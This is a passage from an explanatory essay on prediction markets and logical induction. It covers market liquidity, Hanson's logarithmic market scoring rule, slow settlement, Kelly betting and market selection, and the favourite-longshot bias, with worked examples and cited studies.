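Mancino and colleagues tested whether busier markets forecast better. They ranked the top 1,000 markets by money, number of transactions and number of traders, then measured how far the price was from the outcome ($1 or nothing) in the 679 with usable data. The averages below combine their separate results for accurate and inaccurate markets.

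| | Busiest quarter | Other three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of markets | 171 | 508 |
| Average error a week before settlement | 8 cents | 18 cents |
| Average error a day before settlement | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| Markets more than 25 cents out a week before | 11% | 29% |

The difference is large, but not all of it is mispricing. This measure counts a fair price of 50 cents on a coin toss as a 50-cent error, so the quieter markets may have been about less predictable events. They also had an average volume of nearly $6 million, so they were not thin.

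Evidence on markets with very low volume is scarcer. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares exchanges with forecasting models based on polls. Kalshi was more accurate than every such model in state and Senate races. The exception was its markets on individual House districts, which had low volume and were less accurate. The study attributes this to the weak incentive to trade, though these markets also ran for only six days.

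Comparisons between exchanges do not show that more money means better forecasts. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports an analysis by Clinton and Huang of over 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle. PredictIt, which had the least trading and the tightest limits on stakes, did best. Kalshi's markets beat chance in 78 per cent of cases, while markets on Polymarket, the largest exchange, did so in 67 per cent. But the ranking depends on which contracts are compared and how accuracy is measured, since *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* gives Polymarket better scores than Kalshi in state races.

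Qin and Yang find that Polymarket's forecasts were more accurate in markets with wider spreads. They suggest that obscure questions attract specialists and don't interest casual bettors. If so, a market needs enough money to make a specialist's time worthwhile, but beyond that point its accuracy depends more on who trades than on trading volume.

### A market maker that always quotes a price

The standard cure for thin trading is a program that stands in for the missing partner. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed what is now the best-known kind, the logarithmic market scoring rule. For a yes-or-no question, the program keeps count of the "yes" shares it has sold, q₁, and the "no" shares it has sold, q₂, subtracting any that it buys back. It sets its charges by a cost function, which Gnosis' *LMSR Primer* writes in a form equivalent to

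C(q₁, q₂) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The sponsor of the market chooses the number b in advance. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a very small purchase of "yes" shares is

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

This is always between 0 and $1, and the prices of "yes" and "no" always add up to $1.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. Both counts are zero, the price is 50 cents, and C is 100 ln 2, or 69.315. Someone then buys 50 "yes" shares. C rises to 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1), or 97.408, so the buyer pays about $28, an average of 56 cents a share. The price is now 62 cents.

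The program can lose at most b ln 2 dollars. If the answer is "yes", it owes q₁ dollars and has taken in C(q₁, q₂) − b ln 2. C(q₁, q₂) is never less than q₁, because the logarithm of the sum is at least the logarithm of its first term, so the loss cannot exceed b ln 2. The same argument applies if the answer is "no". *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the general limit as b ln n for a question with n possible answers, whatever the volume of trading.

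A larger b makes the price steadier and the possible loss greater:

| b | Cost of the first 50 shares | Price afterwards | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $43.14 | 99.3 cents | $6.93 |
| 100 | $28.09 | 62.2 cents | $69.31 |
| 1,000 | $25.31 | 51.2 cents | $693.15 |

The rule works even if only one person visits the market. Someone who moves the price from p to r gains b ln(r/p) if the answer is "yes" and b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it is "no". The buyer in the example stands to gain $21.91 or lose $28.09. A trader who wants the highest average gain, and can afford the stake, should move the price to their own probability. Formulas that reward honest forecasts in this way are called scoring rules, and Hanson's rule acts as one when there is a single trader and as an automatic market maker when there are many. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market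 Makers*, show that the market maker behaves like a trader with a fixed attitude to risk (negative exponential utility).

An automatic market maker matters most when a market is small. Polymarket began with one and switched to an order book once it had enough customers placing orders.

### Prices with nobody behind them

In the logical induction criterion, the reasoner acts as a market maker with an infinite liquidity parameter b, because it accepts orders of any size without changing its prices.

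In the algorithm LIA, MarketMaker plays this part, and it loses at most $1 to the firm over all sentences and all days. Hanson's program has the same maximum loss on a single yes-or-no question when b is about 1.44. Hanson's program has no information about future orders and changes the price with each trade, whereas MarketMaker receives the day's orders before it sets the prices.

LIA therefore always has a price for a sentence, but that price may not reflect any trading. Each day it lists prices only for the finitely many sentences in the firm's orders, and Garrabrant and colleagues set the price of every other sentence to 0. On day n only the first n traders on the list may trade, so on day 1 a single program determines which sentences can have a nonzero price. If that program does not produce a valid strategy, "1+1=2" and "1+1≠2" both have a price of 0 that day.

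A price of 0 normally means certainty that a sentence is false, but here it only means that the sentence hasn't been traded. Hanson's rule would start at 50 cents, and LIA could too. The proof that nobody can exploit LIA would still hold, because it uses the prices of untraded sentences only as fixed numbers that traders may look at.

Once somebody trades a sentence, very little trading can determine its price. Suppose trader 10 is the first to trade Goldbach's conjecture, and nobody else places any orders. At price p it orders 1 − p shares, so it buys at any price below $1. All the copies of trader 10 together have a weight of 2^(−10), so if the conjecture is true, the firm gains 2^(−10) × (1 − p)² dollars from the day's purchase. MarketMaker allows a gain of at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. It can therefore leave the price at 0 on day 10, but the price must be at least 29 cents on day 11,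 50 cents on day 12, and 65 cents on day 13.

Together, the copies of trader 10 can lose at most 2 × 2^(−10) dollars, or about a fifth of a cent. That is all the money behind a price of 65 cents on a famous mathematical conjecture, and the trader may have no information about the conjecture. A real exchange with an order book this thin would at least show a wide bid-ask spread, but LIA's price doesn't show how little money is behind it.

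The earlier result about patterns limits this mispricing in the long run for any series of theorems that a computer can efficiently write down. But on every day, infinitely many theorems that no active trader has bought or sold still have a price of zero. As more traders join, the untraded theorems are longer or harder to find.

A company that wants a better forecast of its sales can raise b for that question alone by paying for a larger market maker. Garrabrant and colleagues say that there is no obvious way to focus LIA on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

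### Bets that take years to settle

Even people with strong opinions may not bet if they have to wait too long for their money. In *Prediction Markets: When Do They Work?*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2018) draws on experience as a sports gambler. Bets placed before the season on how many games a team will win usually attract about a tenth as much money as a single ordinary game, even though they give bettors an interest in every game the team plays. Mowshowitz thinks a market needs to settle within days, or at most a few weeks, unless it is very large and concerns something that already affects people's lives, and that presidential elections only just qualify for this exception.

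The main reason is that the money could earn a return elsewhere. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a share that costs 50 cents when the true probability is 60 per cent. The buyer gains 10 cents on average, whether the share settles tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, the same money in a range of investments might grow by half.

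Slow settlement affects the price as well as the amount of trading. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, suppose that traders treat a dollar paid at settlement as worth 1/β dollars today, where β is greater than 1. A trader who gives an event probability q will buy at price p only if q > pβ, and bet against it only if 1 − q > (1 − p)β.

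If β is 1.1 and the price is 80 cents, buyers must think the event more than 88 per cent likely, and sellers must think it less than 78 per cent likely. Discounting therefore removes buyers whose estimates are between 80 and 88 per cent, but only sellers whose estimates are between 78 and 80. With most plausible spreads of opinion, the market loses more buyers than sellers, and the price falls towards 50 cents. At 20 cents, buyers must think the event more than 22 per cent likely and sellers less than 12 per cent, so the opposite happens and the price rises towards 50 cents.

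Page and Clemen studied 1,787 markets from the exchange Intrade, with more than 500,000 transactions. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3 per cent of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4 per cent of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9 and 92.8 per cent. The errors were larger when settlement was more than 100 days away. Only traders with a relatively low discount rate could have made an excess return from these errors, which helps to explain why traders did not correct them.

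*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that the accuracy of prices as probabilities on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the time left until settlement, the subject and the size of trades. Tied-up money may not be the reason accuracy varies with time, since distant events are also harder to predict and people may misjudge them for other reasons.

Maresca tried to isolate the effect of tied-up money by simulating markets in which language models traded. The traders got the same information whether settlement was four days or two years away, and the true probability was known. With the longer wait, the share of their wealth they put into the market fell from 74.9 to 16.9 per cent, but the price moved by 0.72 percentage points. This is far less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Maresca takes from Page and Clemen's data.

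Kalshi began paying interest on open bets in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. In Maresca's simulation, interest raised participation in the two-year markets to 61.6 per cent and recovered about 83 per cent of the lost accuracy. The result suggests that a market can keep most of its accuracy after losing most of its money. However, the simulated traders were language models, which may be more patient or more consistent than human gamblers, so the small effect on prices needs confirmation from real markets.

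### Open bets use up the budget

Logical induction has no interest rate, and its definition of exploitation gives a profit in a million years the same weight as a profit today, so Page and Clemen's cause of mispricing is absent. But traders in LIA have budgets, and slow settlement ties these up much as it ties up money in a real market.

Budgeter counts open bets at their value in the worst plausible world. Suppose a trader with a budget of $10 buys shares at 50 cents each in a series of sentences, 60 per cent of which are true. If each bet settled the same day, the trader could buy one share a day and gain an average of 10 cents on each. If each bet took 100 days to settle, then after 19 purchases there would be a plausible world in which all 19 shares were worthless and the trader had only 50 cents left. One more purchase would take the trader to the limit, and Budgeter would cancel all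 its later trades. At first, the trader could therefore buy only about 19 shares every 100 days, and its average gain over that time would fall from $10 to $1.90.

As in the earlier example of paired Goldbach shares, Budgeter counts only losses that could happen together. Polymarket does something similar for mutually exclusive outcomes, such as different candidates winning an election. According to Mancino and colleagues, it offsets a customer's positions across the group so the customer doesn't have to put up full collateral for each one. Budgeter extends this to every logical relation revealed so far.

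Slow settlement might seem to let a logical inductor go on making mistakes, if the traders who could correct it are always waiting for their money. Garrabrant and colleagues have to deal with this in the proof of their Theorem 4.4.2, which concerns sentences that look random. One of their examples is the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the position of the digit grows so fast with n that nobody can work out the n-th digit in time. (The position comes from the Ackermann function, which soon outgrows any power or exponential.)

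Suppose that a fraction p of such a series is true, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a part of the series with a different fraction. Suppose also that the deductive process eventually settles every sentence. By the theorem, the price of the n-th sentence on day n then approaches p, which would be 10 cents for the digits of π.

The proof supposes that the price keeps falling more than some amount ε below p, and describes a trader that profits from this. The trader buys when the price is low, but before each purchase it adds up its open shares and buys at most enough to bring the total to one. Checking whether a bet has settled can take a long time, so the trader limits the number of steps it spends checking and treats the bet as open if it has no answer by then. This may make it wait longer than necessary, but never causes it to take too much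 risk.

From some day on, the trader's net worth in every plausible world is at least

−$1 + (ε/4) × (total number of shares bought).

The trader pays at most p − ε/2 for each share, and the shares eventually pay at least p − ε/4 on average, so it gains at least ε/4 per share on average. The shares still open might all turn out worthless, but that would lose the trader at most a dollar. Because every sentence eventually settles, the trader can always buy again, and the total number of shares it buys grows without limit. The trader would therefore exploit the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep making the mistake.

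This argument holds however long bets take to settle, but slow settlement can enormously delay the date when a trader reaches LIA's limit on its gains. In an earlier example, trader 100 increased its wealth by 1 per cent a round and reached the limit after about 7,150 rounds, if each bet settled before the next. If a bet made on day n instead settles on day 2n, and the trader commits all its available money each time, the rounds begin on days 100, 200, 400 and so on. The theorem still holds in this market, but the last round ends on a day whose number has more than 2,000 digits.

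### When the answers come too late

A forecaster learns from its record only if it finds out how past forecasts turned out. Theorem 4.3.8, called "Unbiasedness From Feedback", guarantees an accurate average when the answers come in time. It considers a series of sentences that the deductive process eventually settles, together with a rule that selects some of the days. (The rule may also give days different weights between 0 and 1, and it may depend continuously on the prices, but the weights must add up to infinity.) If a computer can work out the truth of the sentence for each selected day by roughly the next selected day, then the average of

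price − truth

over the selected days approaches zero, where truth is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one.

Suppose it takes 2^n steps to decide the n-th sentence. The answer for day 4 takes 16 steps, and the answer for day 16 takes 65,536. The theorem applies to a rule that selects days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, because each answer is ready by the next selected day. It doesn't apply to the average over every day, because by day 100 the reasoner has had time to learn only the first few answers.

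Garrabrant and colleagues use a series of sentences called "clusters" to show what can go wrong. The first sentence is the claim that a certain digit of π is even. The next 10 sentences are all the same claim about a second digit, the next 100 about a third, and so on. The positions of the digits again come from the Ackermann function, so they soon become too large for anybody to work out a digit before its cluster is over. Without an efficient way to predict the digits, a good reasoner should price each sentence at 50 cents.

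The reasoner will nonetheless look badly calibrated. By the time it ends, each cluster contains about 90 per cent of all the sentences so far. The fraction of true sentences is therefore at least about 90 per cent after a cluster of true sentences and at most about 10 per cent after a cluster of false ones, although the reasoner gave every sentence a probability of 50 per cent. It looks well calibrated only when the fraction passes 50 per cent on its way between these extremes.

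For such a series, the criterion guarantees only that the average error keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. The prices still approach the right value, 50 cents, by Theorem 4.4.5. This theorem strengthens the result about random-looking sentences by testing them only with patient rules, which put a limited total weight on the days between day n and some later day f(n). If f allows enough time for each cluster to settle, no such rule can put much weight on a single digit of π, so every cluster counts as roughly one observation, whatever its size.

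Anyone who assesses a real exchange faces the same problem. Intrade had separate markets on whether George W. Bush would win Florida, Virginia and the presidency in 2004, and an error about one would probably have been an error about all. Page and Clemen therefore grouped their 1,787 markets into 597 "competitions" when they estimated how far chance could explain their results. Mancino and colleagues found 19 heavily traded Polymarket contracts that were badly wrong a week before settlement, but 79 per cent of the money in them was in four contracts on the 2024 presidential election, whose errors were closer to one mistake than to four.

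### Sentences that nobody will ever settle

Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some sentences, so shares in these will never pay out or become worthless. Mowshowitz expects people to avoid markets that are unlikely to settle, because such markets tie up money and effort for nothing. In a logical inductor, traders can still profit from such sentences, and this keeps the prices consistent.

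A trader can free its budget before settlement by reselling, as the buy-low-sell-high trader did, because the profit is then cash in every plausible world. Mowshowitz makes the same point about real markets, where a long-term bet can act like a short-term one if trading is heavy and the price moves soon enough for people to close their positions. Traders can also combine sentences, as in the earlier example of buying both φ and ψ cheaply when the axioms prove that at least one is true.

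A trader can also exploit the market by holding shares that might pay. Suppose the price of a sentence that the axioms cannot refute approached 0. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it owned would grow without limit. Because the deductive process never refutes the sentence, on every day there is a plausible world in which it is true and each share is worth $1. The trader's net worth therefore has a lower limit but no upper limit, which by definition means that it exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues use this trader to prove that the price cannot approach 0.

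On a real exchange, the same trader would be up to a dollar poorer and would own many shares that never paid anything. The trader succeeds in logical induction because of how the theory values open bets. Budgeter limits a trader's stakes according to the value of its bets in the worst plausible world, but a trader counts as exploiting the market if its possible gains across all plausible worlds, including the best, have no upper limit. Without this generous way of counting gains, the argument would not rule out the price of an undecidable sentence falling to zero.

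## How prices weight traders by wealth

When traders disagree about a sentence, the price falls between their opinions. Its exact position depends on how much each trader stakes, which depends on how much money they have and how cautiously they bet.

### How much to stake

Suppose someone knows that each event in a series has a 60 per cent chance of happening, and can always buy shares at 50 cents. Every dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so staking everything in every round gives the highest average winnings. But a bettor who does this goes bankrupt the first time an event doesn't happen, and has only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds. The table shows what $100 becomes after 100 rounds in which 60 of the events happen.

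| Part of wealth staked each round | Average gain per round | Wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $450 |
| 20% | 4% | $749 |
| 40% | 8% | $78 |
| 50% | 10% | $3.34 |
| 100% | 20% | nothing |

Someone who stakes half their wealth every time ends up almost broke, even though the odds are in their favour on each bet. A win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and wins are not common enough to make up for this.

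In 1956 J. L. Kelly proposed staking the fraction of one's wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If the price is m and the bettor gives the event a probability p above m, this fraction is (p − m)/(1 − m), or 20 per cent in the example. If p is below m, the bettor stakes (m − p)/m of their wealth against the event. In the long run, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone with the same beliefs who bets differently.

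### A market of Kelly bettors

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out what happens if everyone bets this way. They assume that traders take the price as given and draw no conclusions from it about what other people know. A trader with wealth w then orders

w(p − m) / (m(1 − m))

shares, where a negative number means a sale. Purchases must equal sales, so the orders add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everybody, so the sum of w(p − m) over all traders must also be zero. If we measure wealth so that the total is 1, this gives

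m = sum of w × p.

The price is therefore the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose Alice and Bob have $50 each, and Alice gives an event a probability of 0.8 while Bob gives it 0.3. The price is 55 cents. Alice stakes $27.78 on the event, Bob stakes $22.73 against it, and 50.5 shares change hands. If the event happens, Alice ends up with $72.73 of the $100 and Bob with $27.27. If each gives the next event the same probability as the first, its price will be 66 cents. If the first event doesn't happen, Bob ends up with $77.78 and the next price is 41 cents.

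In general, a trader's wealth changes from w to wp/m if the event happens and to w(1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. If w is the probability that a trader's forecasts are the right ones, then m is the overall probability of the event, and wp/m is the probability that the trader is right given that the event happened. Market prices therefore change as a Bayesian's probabilities would, even though no trader changes their mind.

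Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed beliefs spread at random between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds in which the event happened 10 times, the richest traders were those who gave it a probability of about two thirds. The distribution of wealth almost perfectly matched the probabilities a Bayesian would give to the possible frequencies after seeing the same results.

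They also prove a limit on how far the market can fall behind its best trader. They measure errors by log loss, which charges a forecaster ln(1/q) for each event, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50 per cent always costs 0.69. A forecast of 90 per cent costs 0.11 if the event happens and 2.3 if it doesn't. Let L be the market's total log loss and Lᵢ that of trader i, who started with a fraction w of the money. Multiplying the changes in wealth over all rounds shows that this trader now has w × e^(L − Lᵢ). No trader can have more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and

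L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/w).

If the best forecaster starts with a millionth of the money, the market's total loss exceeds theirs by at most 13.8, about the total loss from 20 forecasts of 50 per cent. The limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount because they find the full amount too risky. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as making full Kelly bets with the belief λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is the bettor's own probability and m is the market price. A cautious bettor therefore acts as though partly persuaded by the market. The price then weights each belief by wealth times λ, so a cautious expert influences it less than an equally wealthy, bolder trader who knows less. Some deference to other people's forecasts is usually wise, however. In an online contest called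 ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all the forecasts did better than 99.7 per cent of the participants.

### If everyone stakes everything

The price means something quite different in Manski (2005), *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*. Manski's traders care only about average winnings, so each puts their whole budget on one side or the other. Suppose they have $1 each, and let F be the fraction of them who think the event more likely than the price m implies. Each of these traders buys 1/m shares that pay out if the event happens. Everyone else buys 1/(1 − m) shares that pay out if it doesn't. The two totals must match, so

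F/m = (1 − F)/(1 − m),

which means that F = m. At a price of 60 cents, 60 per cent of the traders think that the event is more than 60 per cent likely.

If half the traders in this market agree with Alice and half with Bob, the price is 50 cents. If Alice's half raised their probability from 0.8 to 0.99, the price would still be 50 cents, because they were already betting all their money. Among Kelly bettors, the same change would raise the price from 55 to 64.5 cents.

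An onlooker can learn little about the average belief from a price p of this kind. The average is lowest, at p², if a fraction p of the traders have beliefs just above p and the others are certain that the event won't happen. It is highest, at p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p², if a fraction p are certain that the event will happen and the others have beliefs just below p. At a price of 50 cents, the average could be anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent. At 10 cents, it could be anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent, so it could be well below the price, which matters for bets on longshots.

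The result also holds if traders partly defer to the market, provided that each trader stays on the same side of the price. If budgets differ and richer traders tend to hold different beliefs, F becomes a fraction of the money instead of the people. A trader's money counts the same whether they earned it by forecasting well, inherited it or plan to use it to push the price.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied to Manski in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*. They give conditions under which the price equals traders' average belief, and show that the two are usually close in a broad class of models. How close depends on traders' attitudes to risk and how widely their beliefs are spread. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring", because supporters of prediction markets claim that prices predict events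 well, and Manski doesn't dispute this. Maresca likewise thinks the good record of prediction markets stands whatever the theoretical justification.

This is a fair reply for anyone who only wants a forecast, since there is no particular reason to expect an average of opinions to be right. But it doesn't explain why the price should be accurate. One possible reason is that money moves to the people who forecast well.

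### Does money reach the accurate traders?

Economists have long hoped that better forecasters would accumulate wealth and so bring prices closer to the true value. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley call this the market selection hypothesis and trace the idea to writers such as Paul Cootner, who argued for it in 1964. Whether it is true depends on how people bet, how much they save and what they can bet on.

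*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) describes an earlier result by Blume and Easley on betting. If all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of wealth eventually own everything. But if nobody does this, the richest traders need not be the best forecasters. A trader with excellent information who bets too much can lose to one with mediocre information who bets sensibly.

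A group of reckless bettors can look successful for a while. Suppose 1,000 people each stake everything they have, every round, on separate contracts that cost 50 cents and have a 60 per cent chance of paying a dollar. After ten rounds about six of them have any money left, but each of those has 1,024 times what they started with. The group has about six times its starting wealth, while a group of Kelly bettors would have only about 1.5 times. After 20 rounds, there is a 96 per cent chance that all 1,000 are bankrupt. Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued in 1991 that traders who take too much risk could survive as a group because a lucky few would grow rich fast enough. According to Blume and Easley, this argument takes the number of traders to infinity before it takes time to infinity. With any finite number of traders, the group's share of the wealth eventually vanishes.

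Betting styles matter less when people can plan ahead. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, consider complete markets, in which people can bet on every possible outcome, and assume that traders choose how much to spend and save over an unlimited future. In these markets, only beliefs and patience determine who survives. Attitudes to risk drop out, as long as total wealth stays within fixed limits. For independent repeated events, each trader has a survival index,

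ln β − D,

where β measures patience and D is the trader's average extra log loss per round compared with someone who knows the true frequency. Anyone whose index is below the highest loses their whole fraction of the wealth in the end.

If everyone is equally patient, the most accurate traders win, but a thriftier trader can beat a more accurate one. If the true frequency is 60 per cent, someone who knows this but saves only 80 per cent of their wealth each round has an index of −0.22. Someone who believes the frequency is 80 per cent but saves 95 per cent has a higher index, −0.16, and so ends up with all the money and sets the price. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of the original paper's more general theorems, which allows for learning. The index for independent events does not depend on that theorem, because it follows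 from the law of large numbers.

In incomplete markets, accurate traders can lose even if everyone is equally patient. In an example from Blume and Easley, two people buy an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, while the other always expects it to triple and so saves more. They start equally rich, but by the tenth period the one with the correct belief has only 2.5 per cent of their combined wealth. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but the cause is realistic. The better-informed person would win if they could bet directly that the asset won't triple, but the market doesn't offer that bet.

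Even when the best forecaster ends up with the money, the price may be less accurate than it could be. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) models two Kelly bettors with Alice's and Bob's beliefs who bet repeatedly on an event with a true frequency of 60 per cent. Alice's forecast of 80 per cent has a lower log loss than Bob's 30 per cent, so she ends up with all the money and the price goes to 80 cents. If the true frequency were below about 56.1 per cent, Bob would win and the price would go to 30 cents. At exactly the switching point, neither would ever win for good, and by Blume and Easley's analysis the price would keep swinging between their beliefs.

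Kets and colleagues then had both traders stake only 1 per cent of the Kelly amount. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, both survived, and the average price was almost exactly 60 cents. Because the bets were small, Bob's pessimism kept balancing Alice's optimism. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes the same problem in standard models of market selection, where selecting the single most accurate trader removes any benefit from opposite biases cancelling out.

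One trader with a good strategy can be enough to prevent this. *On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (2024) calls a strategy "survival" if it keeps its user from being driven out of the market whatever the other traders do. If at least one trader uses such a strategy, the wealth-weighted forecast converges to the true expected value, however badly the others trade.

### Traders without beliefs

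Logical induction also relies on single traders, but they need not be Kelly bettors, or even have beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ", which is true in exactly the same plausible worlds. It buys shares in the cheaper sentence and sells the same number in the more expensive one, and that number is proportional to the difference in price. If the prices are 50 and 60 cents, it trades a tenth of a share of each and is certain to gain one cent. This rule doesn't assign a probability to φ, so one cannot in general describe LIA's prices as an average of its traders' beliefs.

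Some causes of failed selection are absent from LIA. Its traders never spend anything, so survival doesn't depend on patience. A trader can order shares in any sentence of the language, so an accurate trader doesn't lose because it has no way to bet against a mistake. But overbetting ruins traders in LIA as it ruins gamblers. As in the earlier Goldbach example, Budgeter permanently stops a trader once it has staked its whole budget on an unsettled sentence, even if the bet wins. Copies of the trader with larger budgets keep betting until the first loss, after which the betting rule has nothing left to stake.

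When an expert goes bankrupt in a real market, the market loses their knowledge, but in LIA other traders on the list have the same knowledge. If a reckless program can identify underpriced sentences, another program identifies the same sentences and stakes a tenth as much, and a third does so without ever having more than one share at risk. Each of the earlier proofs therefore needed only one prudent trader, and it didn't matter whether reckless versions of that trader went bankrupt.

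This also explains why a logical inductor avoids the failure that Kets and colleagues found. If 60 per cent of the sentences in a random-looking series are true, and all of them eventually settle, the inductor's prices approach 60 cents, because some trader on the list would profit if prices stayed at 80. A program can compute the average of two biased forecasts, so the list includes traders that bet on that average, and the market doesn't need both biased traders to survive.

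For traders that do make forecasts, LIA has a limit on log loss much like the one for Kelly markets. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state it, but it follows from the limit on gains derived earlier. Suppose trader k makes Kelly bets on a series of sentences with a budget of $1, and can find out how each bet turned out before making the next. Suppose also that prices stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and $1. (Otherwise the Kelly formula could call for orders of unlimited size, which LIA's continuity rule forbids.) The formula for a Kelly bettor's wealth holds at any prices, whoever sets them, so the trader's wealth is e^(L − Lₖ), where L is now the log loss of LIA's prices since the trader began. The trader can't gain more than 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars, so

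L ≤ Lₖ + ln(1 + 3 × 2^(k+1)).

The last term is about 0.69k + 1.8. Being in place k on LIA's list is therefore almost the same handicap as starting in a Kelly market with a fraction 2^(−k) of the money. LIA's total loss is at most 8.7 more than that of the forecaster in tenth place, and at most about 693,000 more than that of the forecaster in millionth place. For the millionth forecaster, the average excess could take 69 million sentences to fall to 0.01 per sentence.

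### What early prices owe to the order of the list

In a Kelly market, the traders' starting wealth acts as a Bayesian prior, the probabilities held before seeing any evidence. In LIA, the order in which the traders are listed acts as the prior. TradingFirm's weights halve with each place in the list, so the first trader has as much weight as all later ones together, and the first ten have 99.9 per cent of the total. The programmer may list the traders in any order, so these ten didn't earn their places by forecasting well.

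Suppose only two traders are interested in a series of sentences. Both are Kelly bettors; the one with Alice's beliefs is listed first and the one with Bob's is tenth, so Alice's trader starts with 512 times as much weight as Bob's. Once both are trading, the price is 79.9 cents, within MarketMaker's small tolerance. If the programmer had swapped their places in the list, the price would be 30.1 cents, although neither price reflects any evidence about the sentences.

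If 30 per cent of the sentences are true, the trader with Bob's belief gains on the other by a factor of about 1.8 per round on average. The table shows how long that trader takes to catch up from different places on the list, if each bet settles before the next.

| Place of the accurate trader | Rounds needed to match the first trader's wealth |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 118 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 million |

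The delay is roughly proportional to the trader's place in the list. If the list orders programs by length, a forecasting method that takes a few hundred bits to write down could be so far down that in practice it would never trade.

One advantage of the steep weights is that they keep lucky traders poor. For any 20 unpredictable sentences, some program guesses all 20 correctly by chance, and it could multiply its money by about a million by staking everything on each guess at 50 cents. But a program that must contain 20 arbitrary bits will usually be beyond the 500,000th place, so it starts with a weight below 2^(−500,000), and its winnings are far too small to affect the price.

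A programmer who knew which forecasting methods were good could improve LIA's early prices by putting those methods at the top of the list. The criterion gives no reason to do so, since it allows any prices on finitely many days. If the deductive process settles a sentence, the order of the list affects only how soon its price becomes right. But the theorems restrict, without determining, the limiting price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, so the programmer's arbitrary choice of order may affect that price forever.

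## Overpriced longshots

Bets on longshots tend to cost too much, and bets on favourites, the likely outcomes, too little. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias. It has survived many decades of betting, even though prices should come to match the frequencies of events if money moves to the traders who forecast well.

When a share's price is low, even a small overpricing loses the buyer a large part of the stake. Suppose a share costs 3 cents and the event it pays out on happens 1 per cent of the time. The price is only 2 cents too high, but the buyer loses two thirds of the stake on average. If a share costs 97 cents and the event happens 99 per cent of the time, the price is 2 cents too low, but the buyer gains only about 2 per cent on average.

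### Racetracks and exchanges

Griffith described the bias in racetrack betting in 1949. The largest study, Snowberg and Wolfers's *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2010), used records of all 6.4 million starts by horses in American races from 1992 to 2001. Betting on horses at random lost 23 per cent of the money staked, partly because the track keeps a cut. Betting on the favourite in every race lost only 5.5 per cent, while betting at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61 per cent. Snowberg and Wolfers found the same pattern in Australia and Britain, but they cite studies of 5,343 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan that found no bias.

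Prediction markets were supposed to do better, and some did. Berg and Rietz found no longshot bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, and Page and Clemen found no significant errors on Intrade when contracts were close to settlement. Kalshi's prices were worse. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected 313,972 prices from the last ten days of trading in 46,282 contracts, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60 per cent of the money paid for them on average, and those costing more than 50 cents made a small profit. The straight line that best fits the errors in the prices of "yes" shares, in cents, is

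average payoff − price = −1.736 + 0.034 × price.

By this formula, a 5-cent share pays 3.4 cents on average and a 95-cent share pays 96.5. Bürgi and colleagues split the contracts into fifths by trading volume and found the bias in every group, including the most heavily traded. But the slope of the line fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in early 2025, and Whelan predicts in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that the bias will keep shrinking. *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, an analysis of 72.1 million Kalshi trades, gives a smaller error, with 5-cent contracts winning 4.18 per cent of the time.

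On Polymarket, whether longshots appear overpriced depends on how one takes the average. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) studied 588 million trades and calculated what buyers of shares below 10 cents would have earned by holding them to settlement.

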